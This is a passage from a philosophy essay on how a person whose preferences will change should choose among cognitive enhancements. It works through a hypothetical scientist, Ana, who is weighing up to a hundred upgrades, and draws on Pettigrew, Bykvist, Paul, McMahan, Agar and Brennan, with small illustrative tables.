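Derek Parfit raised the same doubt about past preferences in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He described someone who, when young, most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He has since lost the desire, and it is unclear whether he has any reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to base a decision on what he wanted ten years ago.

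Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, disagrees with Brandt. His argument starts with Roshni, who is almost evenly divided about going to university. Her late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her, and hoped she would go. Nobody would think it a mistake if Roshni let those hopes decide the matter. People's past selves also make sacrifices for them. Blandine practised her instruments for years, and studied hard at school so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she stopped caring about music, and she now wants to study physics. She owes her university place to her earlier selves' sacrifices, and Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to what they wanted.

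If the earlier Ana accepted months of surgery and gave up some of her Thursdays, and the later Ana enjoys the results, the later Ana can reasonably keep to the limit of forty partly for the earlier Ana's sake. The argument shows only that she may do so, but it still gives her a reason of her own to respect a limit that no longer suits her.

Pettigrew is more cautious about a well-known example that seems to support him. Bill, a lifelong atheist who prided himself on facing death without religion, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, which suggests that his past values count. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed, and that fear is tempting him to act against them. Brenda, by contrast, converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and soon afterwards a car accident leaves her dying. Few people would object if she called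 a priest. A later Ana who wants another upgrade is like Brenda, because her preferences have really changed and she can't dismiss them as a moment of weakness.

In Pettigrew's general theory, a person chooses using her present beliefs but evaluates each outcome by a weighted average of its value to her past, present and future selves. The weights add up to 1, and a self gets more weight the more closely it is connected with the present one. Pettigrew counts three kinds of connection: shared memories and beliefs, shared values, and sacrifices by one self that benefit another.

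For Ana, take the simplest case, in which only shared values matter and the overlap measures them. Today's Ana has a weight in proportion to 1, and the upgraded Ana has one in proportion to the overlap. Writing c for e^(−0.1n), the value of n upgrades is

[1 × (1 + n) × c + c × (1 + n)] / (1 + c) = 2 × (1 + n) × c / (1 + c)

| Upgrades | To today's Ana | To the upgraded Ana | Equal weights | Weights by overlap |
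|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 4.07 | 10 | 7.03 | 5.78 |
| 12 | 3.92 | 13 | 8.46 | 6.02 |
| 20 | 2.84 | 21 | 11.92 | 5.01 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 101 | 50.50 | 0.01 |

If each future self's preferences are weighted by how much they overlap with Ana's present ones, the best number of upgrades is twelve. That is slightly more than she would choose if only her present preferences counted, because the preferences of an upgraded self who still shares many of her values also count. She doesn't go to a hundred, because the self who would be pleased with that shares so few of her present values that its preferences get almost no weight.

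These averages make sense only if the two Anas' numbers are on the same scale. If the upgraded Ana's numbers should be a thirtieth of those in the table, then Ana should stop at ten even with equal weights. If there is no common scale, there is no average and the theory can't be applied. Bricker simply assumes that people can make such comparisons. Pettigrew admits that his rule has another weakness. Its recommendations can change when one describes the same outcomes in finer detail, so he has to suppose that one level of description is right.

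### Judging each life from within

Ana's choice also determines what her later preferences will be. Bricker considers a test on which a person has been prudent if, by the preferences she ends up with, her life was better than any other she could have led. This test gives Ana no guidance. If she would rank nine highest after stopping at nine, and a hundred highest after taking a hundred, either choice would be prudent, and she can't decide between them until she knows which preferences she will have. Bricker also describes a pill that makes a man the willing slave of a wicked master. His life is miserable even by his own preferences, but the pill also makes him prefer whatever happens to whatever might have happened, so by this test he was prudent to take it.

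Bricker therefore compares how well each life satisfies the person who leads it. His example is a philosopher who can take a job in Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. The philosopher now dislikes the countryside, and would go on disliking it if he drove the taxi. Bricker thinks he should move to Wyoming, because he would soon prefer the countryside to the city and be far happier with his life than he would be as a taxi driver.

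Bykvist (2006) reaches a similar view in *Prudence for Changing Selves* by considering a person who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. According to Bykvist, her feelings about a life count only while she is leading it, so how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. If Ana applies this to the upgrades, she should take all hundred, because her present dismay at the laboratory life carries no weight and she will be pleased with that life when she leads it.

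But she can reasonably object that her dismay is part of both lives, because she feels it now, before either begins, and Bricker's average includes it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) sets the difficulty aside by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life.

The same paper shows that two attractive principles conflict. According to the first, a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. According to the second, one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. Suppose we score Ana's attitude to a life with a positive number if she favours it, a negative number if she is against it, and 0 if she is indifferent.

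| | The quartet life | The laboratory life |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's attitudes in the quartet life | 0 | −2 |
| Ana's attitudes in the laboratory life | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she led, she would prefer the quartet life, so by the second principle it is better for her. But she would be indifferent to the quartet life while leading it and pleased with the laboratory life while leading that. By the first principle, only the laboratory life is good for her, so the quartet life can't be better. Bykvist gives up the second principle. The example could equally be evidence against the first, since it is odd to steer a woman into a life that, while leading it, she would gladly exchange for the one she turned down.

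### An objective standard

Bykvist doubts that all the Anas would agree even if they were fully informed and reasoned well, so their informed preferences may not provide a fixed standard. What a person would want with full information still depends on her character, and a drastic change in character can change what she would want.

An objective account of welfare avoids the problem, because it treats some things, perhaps friendship and understanding, as good for Ana whether or not she wants them. This standard doesn't change when her preferences do, so every later Ana should reach the same verdict as today's. Whether it includes a cutoff depends on which things are good for her and how they compare. She should take all hundred upgrades if the understanding she gains can make up for the friendship she loses, but if no amount of understanding can, she should stop while she still has friends.

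Many philosophers find it implausible that something could be good for a person who doesn't care about it at all. Bykvist describes "endorsement" theories, on which a thing must be worth wanting and the person must also want it. He points out that some of these theories still face the original problem. If the quartet life and the laboratory life are equally worthwhile, Ana's preference might break the tie, but we would still have to decide which Ana's preference counts.

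### Making preferences easier to satisfy

If a person's life is as good as she finds it, she can improve it by wanting what she is going to get anyway. Bricker accepts this, and one of his maxims is "Make your preferences conform to the world!" He also imagines a complacency pill that leaves people completely satisfied with their lives, whatever happens. He is less comfortable with the implication that, by his own measure, taking the pill seems prudent even for someone who now finds the idea abhorrent.

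The philosopher Richard Arneson has a similar example, which St. Jules discusses in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these attachments with desires for things like mindless work and television, and he would be more satisfied over his lifetime.

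In an example from Dorsey's *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018), Faith wants to be an astronaut and can become one, but she could instead take a pill that would make her prefer something else. Dorsey argues that welfare can be based on preferences without treating the pill as just as good as getting what one wants. Pointing out that pills may fail wouldn't help, since this one is certain to work, and neither would counting only fully informed preferences, since the pill could change those as well.

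Dorsey's solution is to separate how well off a person ends up from what gives her prudential reasons. Her reasons come mainly from the goods themselves, as she will rank them if she doesn't interfere with the ranking. Faith therefore has a reason to become an astronaut, but taking the pill isn't a way of acting on it. Dorsey calls taking the pill "aprudent", meaning neither prudent nor imprudent, and says that failing to become an astronaut is imprudent. He allows that a gain in satisfaction might be a very weak reason, which could justify swapping one whim for another.

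On this view, Ana should value the upgrades for what they would do for her friends and her research. The later Ana's contentment adds little or nothing, so the case for taking all hundred largely disappears. But Dorsey accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about which ranking a person will have, in which case what prudence requires is indeterminate. Ana may be in that position while she is undecided, because her later ranking depends on what she chooses.

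St. Jules defends a "preference-affecting" view, on which there is a reason to satisfy the preferences people have but no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them. This distinguishes Ana from the man who spends everything on films. He will want a house at fifty whatever he does now, so he is neglecting a preference he will have. Ana will become indifferent to Thursdays only if she takes the upgrades. She can therefore give full weight to the preferences that ordinary ageing will bring and none to those the clinic would create, which leaves her cutoff much the same as under her present preferences. St. Jules also considers a compromise in which satisfying created preferences counts for something, so that a large enough gain could justify the change. In Ana's model even a small weight makes a large difference, as the figure of 4.3 per cent shows.

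MacIntosh, like Miller and colleagues, thinks people should change their preferences only when this serves the ones they have. In his example, one boy owns many marbles and another wants as many of them as possible. The owner, tired of guarding them, offers the other boy five if he comes to want exactly five. If the boy accepts, he gets five marbles instead of none and is also satisfied. In a harsher version, he gets the five only if he comes to hate marbles. MacIntosh thinks it is still rational to accept, although the boy will then have marbles he doesn't want. In both cases, it makes no difference how easy the new preference is to satisfy. By this reasoning, Ana has no reason to take a complacency pill.

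### Choosing what one cannot imagine

A theory that counts the later Ana's preferences needs an estimate of how good her life will be. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) casts doubt on whether people can always make one. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it, as when a person who has never seen colour first sees red. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or what it is like to be her. Having a first child is often both. Prospective parents can't know what life with the child will be like, though they try to decide by imagining it, and the values they use to decide may change once they become parents.

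Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this to people who want to enhance themselves:

1. A choice is rational, by the chooser's own values, only if she has enough relevant information about its outcome.
2. Nobody can have enough information about a transformative experience before going through it.
3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.
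4. So it can be impossible in principle to choose an enhancement rationally.

They illustrate the first step with a game show. A contestant who wants as much money as possible has to pick one of two boxes. One is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, and the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud noise. She has plenty of information, but none of it helps her choose. If the host tells her that purple boxes always contain more money, she can choose rationally.

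Lyreskog and McKeown think someone considering radical enhancement will never get a useful hint of that kind. Nobody has ever had an IQ of 500. Even if someone had, their reports might not be enough. Astronauts who see the Earth from space often describe a profound change in outlook, and the experience seems no less transformative for those who have read earlier accounts.

The game show also suggests a reply, since the contestant can know that the purple box is better without seeing the money. If a thousand people had already been through Ana's clinic and nearly all of them preferred their new lives, she would have some evidence about how she would feel, even without knowing what those lives were like from the inside. Only the clinic's first customers would have no such evidence. These reports might be hard to interpret, though, because a complacency pill would produce equally favorable ones.

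How much Ana needs to imagine depends on which preferences count. If only her present preferences count, she has to predict what the later Ana will do, such as whether she will turn up on Thursdays, which she can perhaps learn from the clinic's records. Paul's problem is more serious for Bykvist's theory, which depends on how the later Ana will feel about her life. It is also more serious for one huge operation than for a hundred small ones, because after forty upgrades Ana will know fairly well what a forty-first would be like, though she will be judging it with different preferences by then.

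Lyreskog and McKeown concede that a person who wants to explore unfamiliar states of mind can rationally choose an enhancement for that reason, and that an enhancement may turn out well even if nobody could have chosen it rationally. They consider the objection that refusing is no better informed than accepting, and reply that a person who refuses already knows what her present life is like and can value it. But knowing that one option is good doesn't show that it is better than the other. If Ana can't form any estimate of the upgraded life, she has no basis for saying that stopping is more prudent. Lyreskog and McKeown don't want to ban such enhancements, which they compare to having children, something people are free to do. They suggest that others should help with the decision.

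### Whether the later Ana is still Ana

This section has so far treated the later Ana's good as part of Ana's own. But Bricker suspects that if he took a complacency pill, the contented person afterwards wouldn't be him, because "[a] sharp enough break in the continuity of one's preferences is tantamount to death". He adds that identity may be a matter of degree, with some cases falling between survival and death.

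Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, and not identity as such. Jeff McMahan has made this into an account of how much a person should care about her own future. As Fabiano (2018) explains in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, the strength of her present interest in a future depends on how good it will be for her and also on how closely she will be connected with the person who enjoys it:

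strength of interest = how good the future will be × degree of connection

McMahan imagines a person who becomes as different from her present self, in intelligence and emotion, as she now is from a dog. In a passage Fabiano quotes, McMahan says she might have "little or no egoistic reason to want to become that way".

Whether this gradual discount produces a cutoff depends on what the connection consists of. If it consists entirely of shared preferences, Ana should stop at nine upgrades, as she should if only her present preferences count. But philosophers usually also include things like memories, beliefs, character traits and intentions that one later carries out. The clinic improves Ana's memory, which might strengthen some of these links. If half of the connection survived whatever she did, the value would rise with every upgrade and she should take all hundred. Preferences would have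 to make up nearly 96 per cent of the connection for stopping early to be best.

David Lewis proposed a threshold instead. In Fabiano's account, Lewis treats stages of a life as belonging to one person only if every stage is connected with every other to at least some minimum degree. If the connection is measured by the overlap and the minimum is 0.2, today's Ana could survive sixteen upgrades but not seventeen. The limit moves as she upgrades, however, because after the first upgrade she can count sixteen more from there. The figure of 0.2 also rests only on a decision about how to use the word "person", so choosing it would not establish where Ana ought to stop.

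How a preference changes may matter as much as the size of the change. MacIntosh asks whether Christ could deter an attack by acquiring Dr Strangelove's taste for retaliation and still be the same person. MacIntosh thinks he could if he reasoned his way to the new preference because it served his love of peace, but not if somebody wiped his brain and reconditioned it. Fabiano similarly contrasts a racist who slowly changes his mind through reflection and experience with one who gets the same result from a drug, and thinks the second loses more of his psychological continuity. Ana's case falls in between, because she chooses each upgrade for good reasons but doesn't reason her way to caring less about her friends. Even so, a hundred small steps would preserve more continuity than one operation with the same result, and Fabiano doesn't object to gradual, moderate enhancement.

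Awkwardly, discounting also gives Ana less reason to protect a distant self from harm. When the connection is down to a fifth, a year of migraines for the later Ana would count only a fifth as much as one for her now. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, limits such neglect by arguing that present and future selves are equally entitled to pursue their own principles. A young athlete may train for a professional career, for example, but she should also get an education in case she later wants a different life. Viganò regards this as a moral requirement and, unlike Bricker, treats prudence as part of morality. The requirement would rule out an upgrade that ruined Ana's health or her capacity to pursue any aims, but not one that merely gave her different aims, since the later Ana could still pursue those.

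In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) argues that worries about identity usually confuse numerical identity, which is being the same individual over time, with narrative identity, which is a person's conception of herself, including her central values and the story she tells about her life. If people are essentially living organisms, as DeGrazia believes, Ana survives her upgrades. She also survives on the usual psychological theories, because she will remember her life before the surgery and keep most of her intentions, or at least her basic capacity for consciousness. Enhancement can easily change her narrative identity, but so can getting fit or mastering a skill.

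Some critics reply that certain traits are so central to a person that nobody should alter them. DeGrazia considers the most likely candidates, including personality and intelligence, and finds no good reason to rule out changing them. Parents try to make their children smarter with books and educational games, and friends are usually pleased when a cynical person becomes less cynical. DeGrazia sees nothing inherently wrong with changing such a trait if the change serves an important aim and the person freely consents.

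This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the clinic would literally replace Ana. It works less well against McMahan, whose discount applies even if her survival is certain. DeGrazia's examples are also fairly mild, such as an academic who wants a better memory and to need two hours less sleep a night. He accepts that extreme changes of personality may leave a person's friends unsure how to relate to her.

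## Agar's case for a limit near the human range

Nicholas Agar thinks that prudence sets a cutoff close to the best that human beings can do now. On this view, Ana could take her first twenty upgrades, which are moderate, but should be wary of the next thirty and refuse the last fifty. Like MacIntosh, Agar tells people to judge a change by the values they have before it. In the earlier models, that standard could lead Ana to stop at nine upgrades or to take all hundred, depending on how her preferences drifted. Agar gets a more definite answer by adding that much of what people now value depends on their having roughly human abilities.

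### Pod people and Job's children

Under Agar's definition, which Blackford quotes, a transformative change warrants a significantly different evaluation of one's experiences, beliefs or achievements. So Ana wouldn't be mistaken if she cared less about Thursdays after such a change, but she isn't mistaken now either, since her present attitude suits her present abilities.

Agar's main example comes from *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a 1956 film in which aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep their memories but can no longer love anyone. They feel much better without the pain of rejection and failure, cooperate easily, and set about converting everyone else. As Davies explains, Agar thinks it isn't objectively bad to be one of these pod people, but that it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would be glad of it afterwards.

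In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, a reply to a series of articles by Danaher, Agar (2014) says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a chimpanzee or a posthuman (a being whose abilities go far beyond the human range). But he thinks his particular values make it imprudent for him to become either.

The reviewer of Agar's 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is suspicious of the film. American anti-communists of the 1950s thought communists had been brainwashed, and the reviewer imagines that Romans thought much the same of the early Christians, and southern segregationists of civil rights campaigners. People who judge a change only by their present values will resist improvements as well as losses. But unlike someone who joined the civil rights movement, the pod people can no longer criticise their new values. Ana's clinic presumably leaves her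 able to reflect, so her case is less extreme than the film's. The film makes it plausible that later contentment isn't enough to justify a change, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much change is too much.

In *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, Agar and McDonald describe a case where nobody's judgement is impaired. Nebel used the same story to show that a person can regret a loss even after a good replacement, whereas Agar and McDonald compare Job's position before and after the disaster. Beforehand, he would have been right to refuse to exchange his ten children for ten others, however fine. Years later he loves his second family, and he would be right not to want the exchange reversed. That later refusal isn't evidence that he should have agreed to the exchange at the start. Similarly, after a hundred upgrades, Ana may be right not to go back, but the clinic can't use that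 refusal as a reason for her to sign up today.

The example is an imperfect match because Job's children die, which is terrible for them as well as for him. If Ana drifts away from the quartet, the other players lose a friend but go on with their lives. That difference may partly explain people's reactions to the story.

The reasoning also applies to someone who is already enhanced. If the clinic's error, imagined earlier, left Ana with sixty upgrades, and she had made new friends by the time anyone noticed, she would have the same kind of reason for staying at sixty that Job has for keeping his second family. So the story supports staying near the life one is attached to, whether or not that life is within the human range. For Agar's readers it is a human life, and his remark about chimpanzees suggests that he would accept the point.

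### Measured ability and human standards

Danaher's *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) sets out Agar's distinction between two ways of valuing an enhancement. Under the objective ideal, having more of a measured ability is never worse for a person than having less. The gains may shrink, so that the first 400 extra years of life are worth more than the next 400. Under the anthropocentric ideal, people judge enhancements by human standards, and value can rise with ability and then fall. An extra 100 IQ points might make someone's life better, while an extra 500 might make it worse.

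Agar thinks that both ideals are legitimate but that enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil attend only to the objective one. He doesn't claim that value eventually falls for every ability, so he has to argue for each ability separately.

Agar explains the fall with a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Prize money is an external good of chess, because it results from playing well and a player could get money in other ways. Working out an endgame is an internal good, because a player can have it only by playing. The computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine 200 million positions a second. If Ana had an implant with the same power, she could win a lot of prize money, but Agar thinks she would miss the experience Kasparov had of developing his talent over many years.

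She might discover new internal goods that only a superhuman player can enjoy. Agar allows for this but thinks such goods have little appeal for people now. According to Danaher's *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Agar points out that chess fans still follow human players even though computers are much better. A fan can read Kasparov's notes and understand his plans, and Kasparov presumably once played at about the fan's level, but nobody can imagine thinking like Deep Blue. Agar calls the ability to imagine an activity accurately "veridical engagement".

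His other example is the marathon. When Haile Gebrselassie won in Berlin in 2008 in just under two hours and four minutes, people began to debate whether anyone would run the distance in under two hours. If runners replaced their haemoglobin with tiny robots that carried far more oxygen, they could sprint for a quarter of an hour or more. They might then need a 262-mile race to challenge them, and Agar expects us to find that race less exciting than the marathon.

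Danaher objects that Agar seems to be explaining what interests people, which is a matter of psychology, when he needs to show what is good for them. Danaher also finds the superhuman marathon quite easy to imagine, since he can picture sprinting and can picture running for a long time, and only has to combine the two. He agrees with Agar about computer chess.

Both objections seem right, and they make it harder to place the limit at the edge of the human range. Plenty of people can imagine living for 200 years more easily than they can imagine what a leading mathematician is thinking. If the limit depended on what Ana could imagine, it would rule out some abilities that humans already have and allow some that no human has.

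Radical enhancement might still be worthwhile despite its drawbacks if it were the only way to get important external goods, such as cures for diseases. Agar answers that people can usually get these by using machines. He imagines a pharaoh who wants a pyramid built and can either alter his labourers' bodies or pay for better equipment to cut and haul the stone. The equipment is the obvious choice. Ana could likewise use better laboratory instruments instead of enhancing her brain.

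That would be enough for Ravi, who just wants somebody to find out why cells age. But Ana wants to understand it herself, which a machine can't do for her. Blackford reports Glover's suggestion in 1984 that people might one day reach the limit of what human minds can grasp about the universe, and that their descendants might then be grateful for an earlier decision to go beyond it. If the biology of ageing turned out to be too difficult for human minds, Ana would need a better mind to enjoy one of the internal goods she already cares about. So internal goods can be a reason to go beyond the human range as well as to stay within it.

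### Relationships

Agar's case is more convincing for people. Agar and McDonald think that too much enhancement threatens people's relationships, which gives almost everyone a compelling reason to reject it. The threat probably grows with each upgrade. The quartet might not notice if Ana had two upgrades, but after eighty she might find her friends' conversation as limited as a small child's, and each further upgrade would make the gap even harder to bridge.

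Davies describes two situations that worry Agar. In the first, a woman radically enhances herself and her partner doesn't. She may still love him, much as adults love children, but she will find most of what they used to do together too simple, and he will no longer be her equal. In the second, both partners enhance themselves. They could still keep up with each other, but Agar expects their interests to diverge widely.

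Davies doubts both predictions. Agar gives no positive reason to think a couple who enhanced themselves equally would grow apart. A woman who tired of Bach would probably move on to more complex music, and so might her husband. Unequal couples could still share a good deal, including food, sport, sex and travel, provided the enhanced partner had something more demanding to do at other times. Many relationships survive when one partner develops dementia, which also creates a large difference in ability.

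But Davies admits that dementia is an imperfect comparison. A person with dementia needs care and may not be fully aware of the gap, whereas an unenhanced husband would need no care and might be painfully aware of it. Radical enhancement could also create a much larger gap than any couple has yet faced. Davies therefore still counts the risk to relationships as a reason against radical enhancement.

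Another reason greater ability can't easily make up for this loss is that Ana wants the companionship of three particular people, even though companionship is an internal good of friendship in general. Davies points out that a committed partner doesn't start looking elsewhere after learning that someone else could provide companionship more efficiently. So the clinic can't compensate Ana by promising that clever new friends will be easy to find.

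The harm to relationships depends on the gap between Ana and her friends, not on how far they are from the human average. If all four players took forty upgrades together, there might be no gap. If Ana took twenty and the others took none, she would still be within the human range but might already find rehearsals slow. A limit based on relationships is therefore partly a limit on how far she should upgrade without her friends.

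### Human values and personal values

Davies and Blackford have criticized Agar's appeal to human values. Davies thinks the appeal is unnecessary because what matters is how important a value is to the person who holds it, not how typical it is of the species. If a man had no close relationships, found his own emotions deeply troubling and wished to be rid of them, it might not be so bad for him to become a pod person. Most people aren't like that, so claims about human values are often a good guide for them.

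Blackford agrees with Agar that no values have authority over everyone regardless of what they want, but doubts that humans share enough values for the argument to work. People everywhere have cared about the survival of their societies, loved their kin and felt some sympathy for outsiders, but these shared attitudes leave room for much disagreement. A longer list might include wanting to act on the world and to have complex experiences, and those desires would be reasons for enhancement. Frustration with human limitations may even be part of human nature.

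In *Humanity's End*, Agar had already conceded that people want longer lives and greater abilities. He worried that enhancement would sacrifice some human values to promote others. This is a reasonable worry, but people rank their values differently, so they will disagree about when the sacrifice becomes too great. Blackford suggests that Agar's argument would be stronger if he appealed to whatever values he and his readers share.

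The biological idea of a species also does little to support Agar's case. Agar defines humans as a population whose members can breed with one another, and thinks there is a good chance that radical enhancement would create reproductive barriers. Blackford replies that these barriers would be mostly psychological and perhaps no greater than those that already exist between social classes or cultures. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, defends Agar's conclusion with a looser definition, on which a species is a group that passes on a common way of life. Humans don't share one with chimpanzees, who pick lice out of one another's hair, which few humans would enjoy. But it isn't clear why losing a way of life should be bad for Ana unless she values it, so the argument again depends on personal values.

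Agar's appeal to relationships survives these criticisms. Blackford assumes that everyone values present social bonds and the empathy that underlies them, and he thinks enhancement shouldn't undermine either. Agar can therefore keep much of his advice if he addresses it to people who care about such bonds, which is nearly everyone, but he can't derive from it a single limit for them all.

### Growing up again

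Children who become adults also lose interests and attachments, yet most adults are glad they grew up. In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), Danaher explains that Bostrom and Ord use this comparison to ask why, if growing up was worthwhile, becoming posthuman wouldn't be too.

Agar agrees that there is something slightly tragic about growing up, but thinks it differs from radical enhancement in two ways. Growing up is gradual, and children acquire their new abilities through long practice, whereas an implant might give someone mathematical ability almost at once. More importantly, adults can make final plans for their lives without deferring to what they might want at a later stage. A child can't yet do this. An eight-year-old may have persuasive reasons for wanting to join the army, but her parents should stop her because her adult self will be better informed and might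 reject the choice.

If Ana expected to become posthuman, she would be in a child's position again. She would have to treat her present plans as provisional, because the later Ana might not want the house she was about to buy. After her first radical enhancement, she might have equally good reason to seek another, and then another, so her plans might never become final. Parents who know what adulthood is like can guide a child, but nobody could yet guide Ana in the same way.

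Danaher thinks Agar nearly settles the question by definition, because Agar defines adulthood as a stage whose judgement no later stage can outweigh. Danaher also doubts that any one stage of life should have authority over the others. The lack of guides seems a smaller problem, because the first posthumans could advise later ones.

In his letter, Agar replies that the authority comes from the rational capacities that adults normally have, even though they sometimes use them badly. Most children want to grow up, so it makes sense for them to defer to their adult selves. Adults who expect to undergo radical enhancement should defer to their later selves in the same way. But those who don't expect it can reject the judgement of an imaginary superior mind that thinks their marriages or their love of Jane Austen worthless.

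This reply doesn't help Ana much, because she hasn't decided whether to undergo radical enhancement. If she decides to have it, she should defer to her later self, who will approve, but if she decides against it, she needn't defer to anyone. Either decision would be right by the standard that came with it, so she can't use that standard to choose.

The danger of never settling down is a better reason to stop. Davies compares it to walking along an endless beach where the sand, the water and the bars get slightly better with every step. If the walkers always go a little further, they never get to enjoy the beach. But most people can decide they have walked far enough, even though they know the exact spot is somewhat arbitrary. Some may stop where they came in, but the others don't have to. Ana could likewise settle down after forty upgrades, or after seventy.

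Agar prefers the human pattern because people don't now regard adulthood as just one more stage of development. Davies replies that this only describes how people see things now. If Ana wants a long period of stable values, she can have it at any level where she stops. The argument gives her a reason to stop somewhere, but not a reason to stop near the human range.

### Unequal uncertainty

Several of Agar's predictions are speculative, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks some opposite predictions are just as plausible. For example, Agar expects very long-lived people to forget who they once were, but an enhancement might strengthen their memories. Agar has a general answer to such doubts because, according to Bronstein, he takes a precautionary approach in *Humanity's End* and requires defenders of radical enhancement to show that they can avoid the bad outcomes.

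Danaher therefore interprets Agar as making an argument about uncertainty, with the same form as an argument for vegetarianism. Someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine but might be gravely wrong can choose a vegetarian meal, because she loses little if meat is fine and avoids a serious wrong if it isn't. Agar's reader is uncertain whether a posthuman life contains goods that could replace the ones she would lose.

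Suppose the goods of Ana's present life are worth 10 to her, and radical enhancement would destroy them. The new goods would be worth 12 by her present standards if they turned out to be real substitutes, and 0 if they didn't. She could get the external goods from machines whether or not she enhanced herself.

| | No real substitutes | Good substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Radical enhancement | 0 | 12 |
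| Staying near the human range | 10 | 10 |

She should go ahead only if the chance of good substitutes is above 10/12, or about 83 per cent. Anyone would find it hard to be that confident about a kind of life nobody has led.

Danaher thinks the argument fails because it treats staying human as safe. The machines that are supposed to supply external goods can also destroy internal ones, as in the earlier example of the surgeon and the robots. If automation reduced Ana's present life from 10 to 6, any chance of good substitutes above 50 per cent would justify the enhancement. Danaher adds that enhancement might help people keep the goods they have, which is also the theme of *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*.

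Agar could answer that chess players kept their internal goods after Deep Blue, because people can play for pleasure even if a machine plays better. String quartets can do the same, but surgeons can't, because they need patients. Moderate enhancement might also be enough to keep Ana employed. The uncertainty may therefore still favour caution, though less for someone who cares most about her work than for someone who cares most about her friends.

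The comparison changes if the alternative is death. Danaher objects that radical enhancement might be the only way for someone to stay alive, so even a small chance of surviving it could make it worth the risk. Agar accepts this in his letter. It can be sensible to jump from a moving car if the car is heading for a cliff. He still thinks people should prefer to survive as moderately enhanced humans if they can.

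### Reaching the same level in small steps

Danaher also asks why someone couldn't become posthuman gradually, with each stage closely linked to the one before. Agar replies that people would want to avoid dementia even if it came on slowly. The example shows that a slow change can be as bad as a fast one. But dementia is bad by almost any standard, including those of people in its early stages, whereas Ana's slow change would leave her more capable and content.

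Davies gives a closer example, in which a young couple who are deeply in love go into politics. They drift apart over many years, until they stay married only to impress voters. Neither regrets the change, and both think their early love was naive. Davies thinks they would still have had strong reasons to resist this change if they had foreseen it. A series of moderate changes can add up to a radical one, and a person may have reason to resist the total change even if she has no reason to regret any single step.

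Gradual change does help relationships in one way, by letting partners influence each other as they change. If Ana took one upgrade a year, her friends could complain when she became impatient, and she could still care enough to listen. According to Davies, Agar wrote with some approval of moving slowly enough that people could still relate to their former selves, their children and their fellow citizens.

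Blackford welcomes the removal of many human limits over relatively few generations, but thinks that moderate enhancement must come before radical enhancement, in small steps with pauses to assess the results and decide whether to continue. Each step would give people more examples to learn from, and philosophers could discuss definite proposals instead of guessing about a distant future.

These pauses would protect people from surprises. If an upgrade caused headaches or made its users cruel, others could see this and refuse it. The pauses would protect them less against drift in their values, because at each pause people would judge by the values they had by then. In the earlier example, Gandhi also paused to think before his sixth pill, but the first five had already changed his values.

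Brennan avoids this difficulty for individuals by spreading the steps across generations. Brennan calls this proposal weak transhumanism and accepts Agar's case against giving any adult a radical enhancement. Instead, one generation would enhance itself moderately, and once its new abilities had become normal, the next would enhance itself moderately from that level. If each generation raised some ability by a fifth, the thirteenth would have more than ten times as much of it as people have now, although nobody would have experienced a radical change.

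Someone born into a later generation still has to get all the earlier enhancements, and for her they might add up to a radical one. Brennan therefore sets three conditions:

1. The effects of any new enhancement must be moderate compared with the person's own baseline.
2. Doctors should measure that baseline when the person is at least two years old.
3. Some enhancements must take place before birth or in early childhood, so that nobody later moves radically far from her baseline.

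The second condition relies on the fact that very small children have only a rudimentary sense of who they are, and that people on average remember nothing from before their third birthday. A baby has no established interests to lose, so if the inherited enhancements come early enough, they shape her first values without displacing any.

Brennan accepts that this plan will disappoint many transhumanists, who probably won't live to benefit from it. Under the plan, each generation decides democratically whether to continue, and humanity must stop if the only available next step is radical. Brennan makes one exception, for people who have fallen far behind a radically enhanced society and want to catch up. They could choose radical enhancement after careful assessment, a procedure Brennan compares to legal voluntary euthanasia because their old identity might not survive it.

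Ana wants to know how many of the hundred upgrades to take. Brennan's first condition would stop her at about the same place as Agar's limit, because she is an adult and her baseline is her present mind. The rest of the proposal concerns her descendants, so it doesn't address her question. Prudential choices are between different lives for one person, but no one person lives through the change from today's humans to the thirteenth generation. Whether that change is desirable depends on which people should exist in the future.

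Ana might also want people to go on playing Haydn and understanding why their ancestors did. Brennan concedes that enhanced descendants might feel as remote from us as we do from *Homo erectus*, and that this would be a loss, though one that comes with progress. The standard for judging the loss changes with each generation, as it did with each Gandhi. But a child born into the thirteenth generation has given nothing up, whereas the later Gandhis had taken over from someone who cared about peace.

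Agar's letter suggests he would agree about the child. He sees nothing wrong with being born posthuman into a posthuman society. But he thinks parents may reasonably prefer human children, since they might not be able to relate to a child whose mind was far beyond theirs. Under Brennan's plan, no parents would face such a gap, because each generation would be only moderately more capable than the last.

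### How precise the limit is

If the damage to relationships is what counts most against going further, the position of Ana's cutoff depends on how steeply that damage rises. Suppose that each upgrade is worth 1 to her by her present preferences, and that the total damage to her friendships after n upgrades is n³/4,800. Then

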